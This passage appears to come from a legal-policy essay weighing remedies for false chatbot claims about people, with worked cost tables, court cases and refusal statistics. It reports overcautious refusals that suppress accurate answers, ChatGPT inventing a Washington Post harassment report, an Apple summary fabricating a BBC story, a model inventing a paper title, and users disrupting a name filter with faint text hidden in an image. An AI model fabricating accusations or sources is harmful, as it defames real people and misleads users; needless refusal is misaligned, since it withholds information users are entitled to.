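If the complainant must prove falsity, half of the people with false claims about them cannot do so, and 300 false claims remain. Twenty true claims are removed because of misleading evidence. If the provider must prove truth, only 30 false claims remain, because the provider finds apparent proof of them, but 120 true claims are removed because it cannot find proof.

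Putting the burden of proof on the provider therefore leaves 270 fewer false claims online and removes 100 more true ones. This rule does better unless removing a true claim does more than 2.7 times as much harm as leaving a false one online.

The source test would require a provider to find an independent document containing a claim or stop generating it. Suppose a search finds a source for 340 of the 400 true claims and for 60 of the 600 false ones, mostly in mistaken press reports. This gives a third result, in which the rule suppresses 60 true claims and leaves 60 false ones. The table counts each remaining false claim as one unit of cost.

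| Cost of removing a true claim | Complainant must prove falsity | Provider must prove truth | Source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 305 | 60 | 75 |
| 1 | 320 | 150 | 120 |
| 2.7 | 354 | 354 | 222 |
| 5 | 400 | 630 | 360 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,230 | 660 |

On these numbers, the source test does the least harm overall if removing a true claim is between half and six times as harmful as leaving a false one. This result depends heavily on how good the search is. If the search missed a third of the true claims, the source test would remove more true claims than the provider's burden would, and would also leave more false ones.

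The proportion of disputed claims that are false matters even more. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 claims were false and each rule had the same error rates as before. Putting the burden on the complainant would leave 100 false claims and remove 40 true ones, while putting it on the provider would leave 10 and remove 240. The provider's burden would then be better only if removing a true claim did less than 0.45 times as much harm as leaving a false one.

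Putting the burden on the provider can also change the mix of complaints, because people with something to hide will notice that complaining works. If it attracted another 600 complaints about true claims, the provider would remove 300 true claims instead of 120. The rule would then do better than the complainant's burden only if removing a true claim did less than about 0.96 times as much harm as leaving a false one in place. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on who complains, and there is some evidence on that.

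### People who complain about true reports

NT1 went to trial with six complaints of inaccuracy and could not prove any of them. Thomas Goolnik had more success without a trial. In 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission accused him and several companies of selling internet domain names that the official naming body had not approved, and they settled. More than a decade later he got Google to delist, in Europe, reports about the case and then articles about the delisting.

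Some people pay companies to bury unwelcome reports about them. In 2023 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories reported on leaked files from one such company, Eliminalia in Spain, whose methods included false copyright complaints against journalists' pages. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about AI libel, has documented dozens of forged court orders sent to Google and other companies to get pages removed. Forged orders matter under the rule in TU and RE because a court decision against the publisher is enough to make a search engine delist the page.

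These cases show that abuse happens, but not how common it is. They come from journalists and scholars who were looking for abuse, and nobody has a similar reason to report honest complaints. They also all concern pages that people wrote, not text that a model generated. Under the source test, a true report defeats a complaint meant to hide it from a chatbot's users.

### A filter that removes the person

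In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and restored it within days. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor in Washington. Li and colleagues describe a professor in Turley's position whom ChatGPT listed among legal scholars who had sexually harassed someone, citing a *Washington Post* report that did not exist.

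OpenAI did not publish its reasons for blocking each name, but if it blocked Hood and Turley because of their complaints, that was a crude response. The blocks stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false accusations, but also from giving accurate information about either man by name. It could no longer explain that Hood had exposed a bribery scandal or discuss Turley's testimony to Congress. Users also showed that they could interrupt ChatGPT by hiding "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image they gave it to read.

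A remedy like this needs another term in the formula. Let C_A be the value of the accurate information that the remedy suppresses whether or not the accusation is true. Removal is then worthwhile only if:

p > (C_T + C_A) / (C_T + C_F)

When C_A is greater than C_F, the threshold rises above 100%, so no amount of proof justifies the remedy. This is plausible for a name block on Turley, because there is a lot of accurate and useful material about him. For Verrill, C_A is close to zero because hardly anyone needs information about him from a chatbot. A narrower filter can reduce C_A in both cases, but the burden of proof does not affect C_A.

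### Models that decline to answer

Providers can also suppress accurate information by training models to decline to answer. Published tests seldom isolate questions about people, but tests on trivia and news give an idea of how many right and wrong answers declining prevents. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on the difficult SimpleQA questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Declining about half of the questions reduced right answers by about two percentage points and wrong ones by 49.

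The result is so favourable because the questions were hard and the models could not answer most of them correctly. The loss of accurate information is larger on easier questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that corrected it rose from 51% to 65%. If the questions were about equally hard in both years, the earlier refusals had suppressed nearly as many accurate answers as false ones.

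Training a model to decline questions about particular people suppresses even more accurate information, because, as Ye and colleagues found, the model also starts to decline unrelated questions. Together, these results suggest that declining suppresses little accurate information unless the model knows a lot about the person. Models know little about most private individuals.

### Press-freedom and privacy groups

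ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, intervened in Hurbain's case with fifteen others, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the publishers of the *Guardian* and *The Times*. According to the European Court of Human Rights, they wanted a presumption that online archives stay intact. They argued that only substantial harm, beyond embarrassment, could justify altering a true report of a public matter. Old reports can become important again, for instance when an obscure person later runs for office. They also warned that news outlets might delete articles to avoid being sued, and that legal costs could force some to close.

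The Court accepted that a chilling effect exists, since newspapers might stop archiving reports or leave out names. It thought the risk acceptable because publishers have to weigh the interests only when somebody makes a request. The five dissenting judges considered the alteration disproportionate and preferred delisting. *European Court of Human Rights issues judgment in Hurbain v Belgium*, by Media Defence, one of the interveners, describes the ruling as an expansion of the right to be forgotten.

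These arguments concern journalists' articles that were lawful when published. They also apply to a chatbot that accurately repeats such an article, because readers increasingly learn of reports that way. They do not support protecting fabricated claims, which press-freedom groups have not been keen to defend. In December 2024, Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw an AI feature that summarised news notifications, after it attributed to the BBC a false report that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself.

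The privacy group noyb starts from the accuracy principle. When it announced Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint in 2025, it argued that a disclaimer does not excuse false statements about a person, and it objected to companies hiding a false statement from users while continuing to process it internally. The first point is compatible with what the press-freedom groups want, but the second could conflict with it, because a provider that must purge a person from its model will probably remove accurate reporting about them as well. An output check would protect Holmen from the false murder story while keeping much more of the accurate reporting available.

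The main disagreement is about press reports that their subjects dispute and nobody can prove true or false. A press-freedom group would keep such a report available, while a privacy group can point out that the provider cannot show that it is accurate. In these cases, remedies short of removal may be more useful than further argument about the burden of proof.

### A notice that the claim is disputed

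Search engines already have to add a warning when they know of proceedings about a page's accuracy. A chatbot could do something similar after a complaint, for example by writing that a newspaper reported Verrill's dismissal over missing money and that he denies taking any.

To include a notice in the same calculation, suppose that leaving up a false claim and removing a true one are equally harmful. Suppose also that a notice halves the harm of a false claim but reduces the value of a true one by a fifth because readers trust it less. A notice is then the best choice when the claim is between about 29% and 62% likely to be false. Below that range the provider should leave the claim alone, and above it the provider should remove it. The percentages depend on these assumptions, but the range will usually include cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced.

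Two Strasbourg cases show that a notice can correct a doubtful claim but only repeats a true one that the person wants to leave behind. In Węgrzynowski and Smolczewski, two lawyers wanted a newspaper to remove an article from its website after the Polish courts had found that it rested on insufficient information. The European Court accepted the refusal to remove the article, partly because the lawyers had not asked for a correction to be added. In Hurbain's case, the newspaper proposed adding further information to the article about the doctor. The Belgian court rejected this because a notice would have prolonged the stigma of an offence for which he had already served his sentence.

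Notices also suit repeated claims much better than fabricated ones. "Verrill denies that he defrauded the club" is unfair if the accusation came only from the chatbot. A provider should therefore apply the source test before adding a notice.

### Quoting and dating the source

A chatbot could write that a judge discharged BH in 2010 and that newspapers reported the investigation of him in 1995, instead of stating that he was under investigation. The ordering rule in GC and Others works well here, with the current position first and the older report second, with its date. Readers can then judge how reliable the source is and how relevant the matter still is.

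Citing the source deprives the public of almost nothing, since the information stays available, and it credits the journalist whose work the chatbot used. It fails when the system invents the source, as ChatGPT did with the *Washington Post* report, so software should retrieve the article and compare it with the sentence before the user sees either. Including the article's date does not solve the relevance problem. Everyone who found the doctor's name in *Le Soir* could see that the article was from 1994, but the Belgian courts still found that it harmed him.

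### Declining only on private individuals

A provider could answer questions about politicians and business leaders as fully as it can, and decline to make accusations against anyone else. This would remove most fabricated claims about the people least able to correct them, while suppressing little accurate information.

It is hard to decide who is private. NT1 had a limited role in public life when he committed his offence and a smaller one by the time of the trial, yet Warby still thought that people dealing with him should be able to find out about the conviction. The European Court noted in Hurbain that someone's public profile can fade and return. The public can also have a strong interest in knowing about someone with no public profile. A parent choosing a tutor has a better reason to ask about a conviction like ED's, for assaulting children, than most voters have to ask about a councillor's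 parking fines.

A model's familiarity with a name is also a poor guide to whether it has accurate information about the person. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about a named person. The model declined by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names switched that default off. It declined when given an invented name. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it recognised the name and gave the title of a paper he had not written.

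A safer rule would make refusal depend on the statement as well as the person. The chatbot could check its output for a source, withhold unsupported accusations against private individuals, and quote and date the source when there is one. A parent asking about a tutor would still learn of the tutor's conviction if a reliable report of it were online.

The refusal should also look the same for everyone, because if a chatbot declines only for people who have complained, an employer may suspect something bad about them. In 2024 the names that ChatGPT would not write became news because there were so few of them, and reporters explained why Turley was on the list by repeating the accusation against him.
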